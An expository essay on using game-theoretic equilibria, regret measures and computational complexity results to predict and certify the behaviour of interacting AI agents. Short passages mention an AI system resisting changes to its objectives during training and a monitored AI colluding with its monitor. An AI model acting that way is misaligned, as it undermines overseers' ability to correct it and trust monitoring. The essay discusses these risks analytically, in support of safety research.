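# Equilibrium analysis as a way to predict and certify the behaviour of interacting AI agents

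## Games, equilibria and what a certificate would have to say

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its models, called games, specify the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions, which is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Antoine Augustin Cournot used the idea in 1838 to work out how much competing firms would produce. Around 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Economists have since used equilibria to predict prices, bids in auctions and traffic on roads.

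Some of these decisions are now made by AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Agents that work for different owners increasingly interact. Can equilibrium concepts predict how they will treat one another, or even certify it before anyone deploys them? A certificate is a checkable statement, with its assumptions written out, that bounds what the agents will do or how much any of them could gain by deviating.

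### Who wants such predictions

In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asks how to predict the behaviour of powerful AI systems across a range of scenarios. It places this question under bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited time, memory or computing power. According to AISI, the best current guesses combine three methods: extrapolating from today's weaker models, computing optimal strategies in a Nash equilibrium (which treats the agents as having unlimited computing power), and computing optimal strategies for agents with limited computing power. AISI wants to know whether another approach would predict meaningfully different behaviour.

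Equilibrium analysis matters in practice because it bears on whether safety techniques will keep working as models improve. Several of those techniques are games. In one, two AI systems debate before a judge. In another, one system monitors a second and reports on it, which fails if the two collude. AISI also leaves open which equilibrium concept suits AI systems, since agents that can show each other part of their code may be able to make commitments that human players cannot.

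Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, while groups of agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders. They classify group failures by what the agents want. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Conflict is failure among agents whose goals partly differ, with an outcome that could be improved for some of them without making the rest worse off. Collusion is cooperation between agents that society wants to compete, such as sellers in a market. If developers could trust an equilibrium prediction, they could use it to learn which of these failures to expect before the agents met.

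### A game with three equilibria

Two agents each choose C (cooperate) or D (defect). Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff.

| | Agent 2 plays C | Agent 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays C | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.58 |
| Agent 1 plays D | 0.58, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.30 |

A strategy may be a single action, or it may be a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability and leaves the choice to a private roll of the dice. The payoff of a mixed strategy is its expected payoff. A strategy profile names one strategy for each agent. Write u(x, y) for the payoff of an agent that plays x while the others play y. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent,

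u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) for every alternative x′.

Both agents playing C narrowly passes this test, because an agent that switches to D alone gets 0.58 instead of 0.60. Both playing D passes by a wider margin, because an agent that switches to C alone gets 0.10 instead of 0.30. The remaining equilibrium is mixed. If the other agent plays C with probability p, C earns 0.10 + 0.50p and D earns 0.30 + 0.28p. These are equal when 0.22p = 0.20, so p = 10/11. When each agent plays C with probability 10/11, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, and each expects about 0.555.

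By the same calculation, an agent does better with C only if it is more than 91% sure that the other will play C too. A modest doubt is therefore enough to make defection the better choice, even though both agents prefer the cooperative equilibrium to every other outcome in the table.

Real systems rarely sit exactly at an equilibrium, so analysts use an approximate version. A profile is an ε-equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy alone:

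u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) − ε for every alternative x′.

When agent 1 plays C and agent 2 plays D, agent 1 could gain 0.20 by switching and agent 2 could gain 0.02, so the profile is a 0.20-equilibrium. The value of ε depends on the unit used. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) measure it as the share of the attainable payoff range that an agent fails to capture. On their scale agent 2 scores 1, the worst possible value, although it gives up only 0.02, because its attainable payoffs against a cooperator range only from 0.58 to 0.60.

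### Correlated play and regret

Nash's definition supposes that agents randomise independently. Agents that watch the same price feed or the same clock need not do so. Robert Aumann proposed a broader concept in 1974. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint action from some known distribution and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, having heard its part x, would do better with something else:

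E[u(x, y) | told x] ≥ E[u(x′, y) | told x] for every x and every x′.

In the two-agent game, a mediator could toss a fair coin and recommend C to both agents on heads and D to both on tails. An agent that hears C knows the other also heard C, so it has no reason to switch. The same is true for D. Each agent earns 0.45 on average, and independent mixed strategies cannot produce this pattern.

A coarse correlated equilibrium asks less. An agent must only have no wish to commit to one fixed action before it hears its part:

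E[u(x, y)] ≥ E[u(x′, y)] for every fixed x′.

Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when each agent has two actions, so an example of the difference needs a larger game. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, uses rock-paper-scissors with a heavy penalty for ties (a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6 to each player). A mediator tells one player to play scissors and the other to play paper, choosing who gets which with equal chance. Following the mediator earns 0 on average. Committing beforehand to rock also earns 0, while committing to paper or scissors earns −3.5 or −2.5 because of the ties, so the scheme is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows that the other was told to play scissors and can earn 1 instead of −1 by switching to rock. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated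 equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Agents can satisfy a weaker concept more easily, but a prediction that uses it rules out less.

The weaker concepts earn their place because they correspond to something an outsider can compute from a log. Suppose an agent played x₁, x₂, … over T rounds while the others played y₁, y₂, …. Its regret is how much more it would have earned per round with the best single fixed action:

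regret = max over x′ of (1/T) Σ [u(x′, yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ)].

Swap regret allows finer second thoughts. It is how much more the agent would have earned by replacing each action it used, wherever it used it, with a better one. With f standing for any rule that replaces actions with actions,

swap regret = max over f of (1/T) Σ [u(f(xₜ), yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ)].

Hartline gives a short proof of the correspondence, using a mediator who picks a past round at random from the log and recommends to each agent the action it took in that round. The agents have no regret exactly when the frequencies of joint actions in the log form a coarse correlated equilibrium. The same is true of swap regret and correlated equilibrium. If no agent's total regret over T rounds exceeds R, the match is approximate, with an error of the order of R/T. *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria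 of General-Sum Games* (2025) restates this standard result.

The match concerns the whole log of play, not where play ends up. For example, two agents that alternate forever between both playing C and both playing D never settle, and each earns an average of 0.45 a round. Against the same opponent moves, each would have earned 0.44 by always playing D and 0.35 by always playing C, so neither has any regret.

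One more measure comes from two-player zero-sum games such as poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium of such a game pays a given player the same amount. The exploitability of a strategy x is what the opponent can earn against it beyond that amount. With w for the opponent's payoff and V for its payoff at equilibrium, the formula in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) comes to

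exploitability of x = max over y of w(x, y) − V.

Outside zero-sum games there may be no single V to subtract. The two-agent game, for example, has equilibrium payoffs of 0.60, 0.555 and 0.30. Researchers can still add up the most each agent could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) calls this total NashConv. It is 0.22 when one agent cooperates and the other defects, and zero at any Nash equilibrium.

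In a zero-sum game, as Hammond and colleagues note, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. A developer can therefore certify a poker program without predicting its opponents. In games that are not zero-sum, this guarantee is lost along with V. An agent that plays C because both playing C is an equilibrium gets 0.10 if the other agent defects.

### Whose payoffs go in the table

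The analysis so far has assumed that the numbers in the table are known. For deployed agents, an analyst can look for them in at least four places, which can give different numbers.

The developer trained the agent with a reward, a numerical score that strengthened some behaviours and weakened others. The reward is exact, but it scored training episodes, and an agent in deployment usually acts without it. The prompt, the owner's written instructions to the agent, does apply in deployment, but it is in words. An instruction such as "Get a good price and stay on good terms with the supplier" does not specify how much money good terms are worth. The owner's aims also go beyond what the owner wrote down. Predicting the agent's behaviour requires knowing its actual dispositions, meaning what it would choose in each situation.

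Sourbut and colleagues formalise part of this gap by giving each situation two tables over the same actions, one with the agents' payoffs and one with those of their principals (the people the agents act for). In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront, but if both cars pick the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The motorway is then better whatever the other car does (3 against 2, or 6 against 0), so the only equilibrium puts both cars on it. But a passenger may have wanted the sea view, and an analyst who filled in the table from the passengers' wishes would have computed the equilibrium of a different game from the one the cars were playing. Sourbut and colleagues also show that even when each agent shares its principal's preferences and responds optimally,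 the principals can lose an arbitrarily large amount of welfare in a game's only equilibrium.

Two further complications are specific to AI. First, economists usually take a player's payoffs as fixed, but developers can change an AI system's objectives by training it further in response to its behaviour. AISI notes that a system aware of being in training may have an incentive to avoid that change. If so, its behaviour in training would be poor evidence of what it will pursue later. Second, an agent whose decisions come from a large language model may not maximise anything. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) replaces explicit payoff maximisation with the reasoning that the model generates, which is probably closer to how such agents work. But its definition of equilibrium still requires that no agent benefit from changing its behaviour, and determining that benefit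 requires a payoff table.

Realistically, then, the analyst knows the payoffs only within bounds, from samples, by inference from behaviour, or for only some outcomes. In the two-agent game, even a small error in the payoffs can change the equilibria. If a lone defector actually gets 0.61 rather than 0.58, both agents playing C is no longer an equilibrium, and the only one left is both playing D.

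### Four claims that sound alike

"The agents are in equilibrium" can stand for any of four claims. They need different evidence.

| Claim | What an analyst needs in order to test it |
|---|---|
| Checking claim: this profile is an equilibrium | All agents' payoffs, and the strategy each agent uses |
| Universal claim: every equilibrium has a given safe property | All agents' payoffs or goals, every strategy open to them, and an exact statement of the property |
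| Convergence claim: the agents will reach an equilibrium | How each agent chooses and learns, where play starts and how long it lasts, as well as the payoffs |
| Record claim: past play was close to an equilibrium | A log of actions, and what other actions would have paid in the same rounds |

The checking claim is the easiest to test, at least in a small game. It bounds what anyone could gain by deviating, so an owner can know that replacing the agent would bring no advantage while the others stay as they are. It does not establish that the agents will play the profile that was checked, since both agents playing D passes the check with ten times the margin of both playing C.

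Rational verification is the automatic checking of systems whose agents act in their own interest. Computer scientists in this field treat whether a property holds at some equilibrium and whether it holds at all of them as separate problems, and *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) defines both. E-Nash, the problem that Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) study most closely in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, asks only whether some equilibrium satisfies a requirement. For the two-agent game and the requirement "the agents do not both defect", the answer is yes, but this is not reassuring because the requirement does not hold at every equilibrium.

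*Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) gives a small example that also shows a problem with the stronger version. Two agents each set a switch. Their principal wants the second switch on but can see only the first. The game has two equilibria. The first switch is off in both, and the second is on in only one. If the principal sees the first switch off, both equilibria fit the observation but only one is good, so there is no guarantee. If the principal sees it on, no equilibrium fits, so the statement "every equilibrium that fits is good" is vacuously true. A verifier would then return a yes even though the observation shows that the agents are not playing an equilibrium.

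The universal claim is therefore guaranteed only if the agents play an equilibrium. "Each agent expects at least 0.30" is true at all three equilibria of the two-agent game, but it fails if agent 1 plays its part of the cooperative equilibrium while agent 2 plays its part of the other, which leaves agent 1 with 0.10. This can happen even if both agents are rational, since each may be responding correctly to a wrong guess about the other. *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (2024) treats verification under common knowledge of rationality (every agent is rational, knows that the others are, and so on) as a more demanding test than verification over Nash equilibria, because it has to cover every Nash equilibrium and may have to cover other profiles too.

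Hammond and colleagues staged such a mismatch with two copies of GPT-3.5, an old language model. They trained one copy on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the copies on conflicting rules, the results are little evidence of how often such clashes would arise on their own. They do show that two agents can fail to clear a path even when each follows a rule that works well among agents who share it.

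The convergence claim is needed to close that gap, and it cannot be established from payoffs alone. Two pairs of agents with identical payoffs can end up behaving differently because they learn differently or start from different expectations. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) offers a theoretical argument that general-purpose language-model agents can move towards equilibrium during play through their own reasoning, without special joint training. A general result for all games would have to overcome the problem that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in the worst case. Convergence alone would not certify safety, because the agents may reach the equilibrium in which both defect. Behaviour is certified when the universal claim and the convergence claim both hold for the same game and equilibrium concept. The certified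 property must also suit the purpose. If the two agents are sellers and C means holding a high price, a competition authority wants the equilibrium in which both defect.

The record claim requires the least knowledge of how the agents work, which makes it attractive to regulators. It can be checked without source code, and Hartline describes audits that work even when a seller's costs are unknown, by finding the costs that would minimise its swap regret. But the claim describes past behaviour, and it applies to future behaviour only if the agents and their surroundings stay much the same. Further training or a new prompt can change the agents suddenly. The claim also evaluates each agent's actions given what the others actually did, so it cannot distinguish a good equilibrium from a bad one. For example, if both agents defect every day for a year, both have zero regret and zero swap regret.

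## How hard it is to compute an equilibrium, and what that implies for prediction

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no practical way to find one. For two agents with two actions each, a few lines of algebra are enough. In larger games, we can guess which actions each agent uses with positive probability, then solve the equations that make those actions equally good. But the number of possible guesses grows exponentially with the number of actions. For two agents with 50 actions each, there are about 10³⁰, far too many for any computer to try.

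Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input (here, the payoff table). For decades nobody knew whether an efficient method for finding equilibria existed, but since the mid-2000s there has been strong evidence that none does, even for two agents. This makes prediction harder because an analyst may be unable to compute an equilibrium, and the agents may be unable to reach one.

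### A search that always succeeds

The usual way to show that a problem is hard is to show that it is NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. An assignment that does so is the proof of a yes. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most computer scientists believe that none has an efficient algorithm.

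Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium is trivial by this standard, since the answer is always yes. There is good reason to doubt that finding one is as hard as satisfiability. Suppose someone could translate formulas into games so that any equilibrium of the game revealed whether the formula was satisfiable. For an unsatisfiable formula, the equilibrium would then be a short proof that no assignment works. If every unsatisfiable formula had such a proof, NP would equal coNP, which few computer scientists believe. Yannakakis (2008) points out in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* that the same reasoning applies to any search problem in which a solution always exists and is easy to check.

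In 1991, the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined a separate class for such problems, PPAD ("polynomial parity argument, directed"). Its central problem involves following a line.

In this puzzle, a graph has 2ⁿ nodes, each labelled with a string of n bits. Each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The graph is too large to draw, but a short program returns the neighbours of any node. The puzzle supplies the start of one line, a node with an arrow going out and none coming in. That line must end somewhere, because the graph is finite and the line cannot run into itself without giving some node two incoming arrows or giving the start node one. The task is to find that end, or the end of any other line.

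Walking along the line always leads to a solution, but it can take about 2ⁿ steps, which is again about 10³⁰ for 100-bit labels. PPAD consists of the search problems that translate efficiently into this puzzle. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it, so an efficient algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would solve them all.

Papadimitriou took the structure from an existing algorithm for games. Lemke and Howson's method for two-player games, from the 1960s, moves step by step from an artificial starting point to an equilibrium, and its steps form such a line. On some games it takes exponentially many steps.

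Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard, and such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. One piece of evidence that they are hard is that decades of effort have produced no efficient algorithm. Another comes from the closely related problem of finding fixed points. In 1989, Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved that any algorithm that can only query a function, without looking inside the program that computes it, needs exponentially many queries to find an approximate fixed point.

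### Games that do arithmetic

A fixed point of a function F is a point x with F(x) = x. Brouwer's theorem guarantees one for every continuous function from a ball or a cube to itself. Nash derived his theorem from Brouwer's by constructing, for each game, a function whose fixed points are the game's equilibria. Finding an equilibrium is therefore no harder than finding a fixed point. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the converse for games with four or more players by showing how to turn a fixed-point problem into a game whose equilibria encode the solutions. Finding approximate fixed points is PPAD-complete, so finding equilibria is PPAD-complete too.

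The idea is to design incentives so that the agents' equilibrium probabilities give the result of a calculation. Suppose four agents, a, b, c and w, each choose 0 or 1, and P(a) is the probability that a chooses 1. Agent w chooses 1 to bet on a and b, earning one point for each of them that chooses 1, or 0 to bet on c, earning one point if c chooses 1. Payoffs here therefore go up to 2. Agent c earns one point if it makes the same choice as w.

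If P(c) were greater than P(a) + P(b), agent w would bet on c by choosing 0, c would copy w, and P(c) would be 0, which is a contradiction. If P(c) were smaller, w would choose 1, c would copy w, and P(c) would be 1. So at every equilibrium, the agents' separate incentives make P(c) equal to P(a) + P(b), capped at 1.

Similar devices can multiply by a constant or compare two numbers. With enough of them, a designer can connect agents to compute a given function F and feed the output back in as the input. The agents are in equilibrium only when F(x) = x. In Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou's construction, each agent interacts directly with at most three others. A final step turns this network into a four-player game in which each player acts for many of the original agents.

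Two research teams soon extended the result to three players, and Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete as well. They store the variables of the calculation in the probabilities of two mixed strategies and adjust the payoffs slightly so that the equilibrium conditions perform each operation. Before this proof, many researchers had hoped, with reason, that two-player games would be easier. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has a rational equilibrium, whereas Nash had found three-player games in which every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, which a computer cannot write exactly as fractions.

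### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

An analyst might accept an ε-equilibrium instead of an exact one. How much easier the approximate one is to compute depends on how ε relates to n, the number of actions.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium does not help if ε shrinks as the game grows. Chen and colleagues show that finding an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/nᶜ is PPAD-complete for any c greater than 0. They conclude that no algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

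Finding an ε-equilibrium is easier when ε is fixed, for example at 0.05 for games of every size. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found an algorithm for this case based on sampling. If each agent draws about (log n)/ε² actions at random from its mixed strategy in an exact equilibrium and plays the sampled actions with equal probability, the averages are accurate enough that, with positive probability, no agent can gain more than ε by switching to another action. Some ε-equilibrium therefore always has this form, and the algorithm finds one by trying every possible sample. Its running time is on the order of n raised to the power (log n)/ε². This is called quasi-polynomial because, for fixed ε, it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm can still be impractical, since with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 690, even before including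 the constant that the formula omits.

Aviad Rubinstein later showed that substantial improvement is unlikely. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, describes the result as a matching lower bound: if the hardest PPAD problems take close to exponential time, then finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. The bound applies only when ε is below some constant, so efficient algorithms may still exist for larger errors.

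An approximate equilibrium with a large ε can be far from every exact equilibrium, because ε limits only how much an agent can gain by changing its strategy. Suppose each agent in the two-agent game from the previous section cooperates with probability 1/2. An agent then expects to earn 0.395 and would earn 0.44 by defecting, so this is a 0.045-equilibrium. In the exact equilibria, each agent cooperates with probability 0, 10/11 or 1.

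### Checking one equilibrium and certifying all of them

Checking whether a strategy profile is an equilibrium is easier than finding one. Given the profile and an explicit payoff table, a computer calculates what each agent would get from each of its actions if the other agents kept their strategies, then checks whether the best action would give the agent more than it gets under the profile. For two agents with 1,000 actions each, this takes a few million multiplications.

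The word "explicit" matters because the table can be enormous. With 50 agents and two actions each, it has about 10¹⁵ cells. An agent that writes messages has more possible messages than any table could list.

A safety certificate usually has to show that every equilibrium has some safe property, so checking a single strategy profile is not enough. Showing this is harder than finding an equilibrium. Gilboa and Zemel proved the first hardness results of this kind. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) strengthened most of them with a single construction that turns any logical formula into a two-player game.

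In this game, each player names a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause of the formula, or a fallback action f. The formula is true when every clause contains at least one true literal. With n variables, the payoffs are as follows (they fall outside the usual 0-to-1 range, which doesn't affect the equilibria).

- Two players that name literals get 1 each, unless one literal is the negation of the other, in which case both get −2.
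- A player that names a variable against a literal gets 2, or 2 − n if the literal belongs to that variable.
- A player that names a clause against a literal gets 2, or 2 − n if the literal appears in that clause.
- A player that names f gets 1 against anything except f, and 0 against f.
- Every other choice gets −2.

Suppose an assignment makes the formula true, and each player chooses with equal probability among the n literals that are true under it. The players never contradict each other, so each gets 1. A player that switched to naming a variable would get 2 − n with probability 1/n and 2 otherwise, which averages 1. Naming a clause gets at most 1, because each clause contains at least one of these n literals. Naming f also gets 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

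If the assignment leaves some clause false, a player can get 2 every time by naming that clause, so the players are not in equilibrium. The variable actions keep players from leaving a variable out, since naming the omitted variable would earn more than 1. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that in the only other equilibrium, both players name f and get 0.

Let f stand for a safe action, such as declining a deal. Both agents decline at every equilibrium exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so certifying the game means proving that no assignment satisfies it. The same construction shows that a range of other questions are hard.

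| Question about a two-agent game | Difficulty | A certificate that would need the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does agent 1 ever use action x at some equilibrium? | NP-hard | "The agent never takes the dangerous action x" |
| Does agent 1 avoid action x entirely at some equilibrium? | NP-hard | "The agent always uses safeguard x at least sometimes" |
| Does some equilibrium give the agents a total of at least k? | NP-hard | "Sellers cannot jointly earn more than k" |
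| Is there more than one equilibrium? | NP-hard | "This prediction is the only one" |
| How many equilibria are there? | #P-hard (at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments) | "We have examined them all" |

The first four certificates are true when the answer to the question is no, so issuing them is coNP-hard. This follows directly from Conitzer and Sandholm's results, although they do not put it in those terms. In practice, once a critic finds a bad equilibrium, anyone can check it in seconds, but a certifier who believes there is none may have no short proof unless NP = coNP.

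Games closer to those AI agents face are no easier. Conitzer and Sandholm also consider games in which agents know their own preferences but not each other's. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium without randomisation is NP-hard, even for two players. For games that move through a series of states, the same question is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is probably much larger.

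The theorems make it very unlikely that any method works efficiently on every payoff table, but they don't rule out certifying a particular game. Exhaustive search can solve small games, and modern software can solve many satisfiability problems with thousands of variables.

### Which equilibrium?

If the game has several equilibria, as the two-agent example does, predicting the agents' behaviour requires picking one. One option is to pick the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but finding it is NP-hard, as the table shows. Another is to model how the agents reach an equilibrium, which can be even harder.

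In an example from Yannakakis, each agent is a node in a network and chooses +1 or −1. An agent is satisfied if its choice matches the sign of the weighted sum of its neighbours' choices. If unsatisfied agents switch one at a time, the process always settles at an equilibrium. Finding some equilibrium of this game is complete for PLS, a class based on step-by-step improvement, as PPAD is based on following a line. Finding an equilibrium that the process can reach from a given starting position is PSPACE-complete.

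John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's well-known theory of equilibrium selection starts from a shared initial guess about what everyone will do and gradually replaces the guess with the actual game, tracking the equilibrium as it moves. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved that carrying out this procedure is also PSPACE-complete, as is computing any of the equilibria that Lemke and Howson's algorithm could return. So the theories that would give a unique prediction can require more computation than finding an arbitrary equilibrium, and the agents would need to follow the same theory for the prediction to come true.

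### "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market"

This slogan comes from Kamal Jain, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, and Papadimitriou and others have often repeated it. The argument behind it is that if agents in every game reached an equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps, then simulating them on a computer until they settled would be an efficient algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem. If no such algorithm exists, then in some games the agents do not reach an equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps.

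AI agents already run on computers, so it is hard to object that they may do something a computer cannot simulate efficiently, as a critic could about people in human markets. Their hardware is far better than a laptop, but that doesn't help much. If the only method is to walk along the line, a machine a million times faster can handle labels only 20 bits longer.

The conclusion still applies only to some games. Roughgarden adds that hardness may not be the worst problem with Nash equilibrium, because having many equilibria already weakens its predictions. He also thinks that a critic should propose an alternative, and he suggests correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, which a computer can find efficiently. But he notes that this doesn't show that players will reach an equilibrium, because a sophisticated algorithm may find one quickly without resembling anything the players do. The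 next section considers whether agents reach an equilibrium through their own learning.

Defenders of equilibrium prediction have several replies.

**Hard games may be rare.** The theorems are about the worst case, and their proofs use games built to encode circuits. The simplex algorithm, which businesses have long used for planning problems, takes exponential time on contrived inputs but is fast on almost all others. Games may be similar, and Bárány, Vempala and Vetta gave this idea some support by showing that an efficient algorithm solves two-player games with randomly drawn payoffs.

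Smoothed analysis is a stricter test, in which an adversary picks the worst input and small random errors then disturb every number in it. Spielman and Teng showed that the simplex algorithm is efficient under this test, which suggests that small changes to the input usually remove its bad cases. Researchers conjectured that two-player equilibria could also be computed efficiently under this test. Chen and colleagues refuted this, assuming that PPAD problems are hard even for randomized algorithms.

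Small changes to the payoffs do not, in general, make a hard game easy to solve, which matters when an analyst knows the payoffs only roughly. If every payoff changes by at most δ, an exact equilibrium of the changed game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the original, because the payoff from staying put and the payoff from deviating each change by at most δ. A fast algorithm for slightly changed games would therefore find good approximate equilibria of the original games, and that problem is PPAD-complete. This does not show that hard games are common. Interactions between deployed agents probably resemble neither games with random payoffs nor games built to encode circuits, and complexity theory cannot establish which games will come up in practice.

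**Many useful games are easy.** This is the best reply for an analyst who knows what kind of game the agents are playing. In a two-player zero-sum game, let A be the table of the first player's payoffs, with its own actions as rows and the opponent's as columns. The first player looks for probabilities x and the largest number v such that

v ≤ Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ for every opposing action j.

This is a linear program (the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints), which can be solved efficiently. The solution gives the payoff that the player can guarantee and the strategy that guarantees it. This efficiency does not extend to zero-sum games with more than two players. As Roughgarden notes, any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player whose payoff cancels out the other two, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as two-player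 games in general.

Potential games always have an equilibrium without randomisation, but agents don't always reach it quickly. Congestion games are an example. Each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each road depends only on how many agents use it. Rosenthal found a quantity, the potential, that falls by exactly the amount of time an agent saves whenever it switches to a faster route. Since the potential cannot fall forever, agents that keep improving their own routes must eventually reach an equilibrium, but this can take exponentially many steps. Yannakakis reports that finding an equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete even when delays rise linearly with traffic.

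The rank of a payoff table is the number of independent patterns in its rows. If either player's table has a small rank k, an algorithm can also find equilibria efficiently, in time of the order of n to a power proportional to k.

Economists often use equilibrium to describe behaviour they have already observed, by asking whether some set of payoffs would make that behaviour an equilibrium. On this view the players need not compute anything, just as a ball need not solve equations to fall. *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2013) argues that complexity still matters, because an explanation is questionable if it requires the players to have solved an intractable problem. But it also proves that observers can often find a better explanation.

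Barman and colleagues start with pairs of mixed strategies that an observer has seen two players use in the same game. Payoff tables explain these data if they make each pair a strict equilibrium, in which the actions each player uses are exactly its best responses. (Without strictness, a game in which every outcome gave the same payoff would explain any data.) A linear program can test whether such tables exist. Barman and colleagues then ask how low the smaller of the two players' payoff-table ranks can be.

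Their central theorem is that if the data have any explanation, they have one whose rank is at most the number of observations. For example, ten observations of a game with 1,000 actions never require a rank above ten. Two further theorems apply when the data contain no special coincidences and there are no more observations than each player has actions. Under the first, the rank need not exceed 2s + 1 if one player never mixes more than s actions. Under the second, it need not exceed 2κ if the data can be divided into κ groups so that, within each group, no two of one player's strategies share an action.

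Barman and colleagues also construct data that only games of high rank can explain. Both players mix evenly over the first two actions, then over the first three, and so on up to all n. Any game that explains these data has rank at least n − 1. They take this as a strong hint that some behaviour has only intractable explanations, but the example does not demonstrate it, because one game that explains the data pays both players 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, and an equilibrium of that game is easy to find.

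These results weaken the hardness objection when equilibrium is used to explain a limited record of behaviour, but much less when it is used to predict. Barman and colleagues state that they test whether an explanation exists and do not recover the real payoffs, so a simple game that fits ten observations may mispredict the eleventh. A certifier who works before deployment may have no observed behaviour to explain.

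### When the agents are limited too

The analysis so far has assumed that agents could use any strategy, however complicated. In at least two recent models, limits on what agents can compute or perceive change what an analyst can predict.

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) limits the complexity of strategies. Each agent commits in advance to a sequence of actions that eventually repeats, and an agent with more computing power can sustain a longer repeating pattern. The paper applies this to matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

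Suppose both agents must use patterns of the same length, so the patterns stay aligned forever. For any pair of patterns, at least one agent earns no more than 1/2 on average. That agent could gain at least 1/2 by switching to the pattern that beats the other's move in every round, which would earn 1.

If the patterns differ slightly in length, their alignment shifts with each repetition. When player 1 repeats heads-tails and player 2 repeats heads-tails-tails, each position in one pattern meets each position in the other exactly once over six rounds, and both agents average 1/2. Player 1 would gain only 1/6 by always showing tails instead. As the patterns get longer, the possible gain can shrink to zero. Li and Deng prove that agents whose power is almost but never exactly equal can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game.

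This fails again if agents may use less power than they have. One agent's pattern is at least as long as the other's. If that agent earns less than 2/3, it can shorten its pattern to match its opponent's length and win every round, gaining more than 1/3. If it earns 2/3 or more, its opponent earns at most 1/3 and can reverse all its own moves to earn at least 2/3. Either way, one of the agents can gain at least 1/3, however powerful they are.

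Li and Deng interpret the lack of an equilibrium as a reason for AI agents to keep trading. The model gives little support for this, since it contains no goods or prices and its agents never adjust to what they observe. The agents also lack private randomness, which language-model agents often have because they usually sample their outputs. A sounder conclusion is that Nash's existence theorem depends on the strategies available, so an analyst who restricts agents to what they can actually compute can no longer assume that an equilibrium exists.

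*Limited-perception games* (Jia and Rinard, 2024) models agents that each see a simplified version of the true payoff table, for example with every payoff cut to a certain number of decimal places. A more capable agent sees more detail. Each agent maximises the worst payoff it could expect across all the tables that might be the true one.

An equilibrium still exists in this model, but it is more complicated. The weaker agent does not know what the stronger one sees, so it has to consider a response to every view the stronger agent might have. There can be exponentially or even infinitely many such views.

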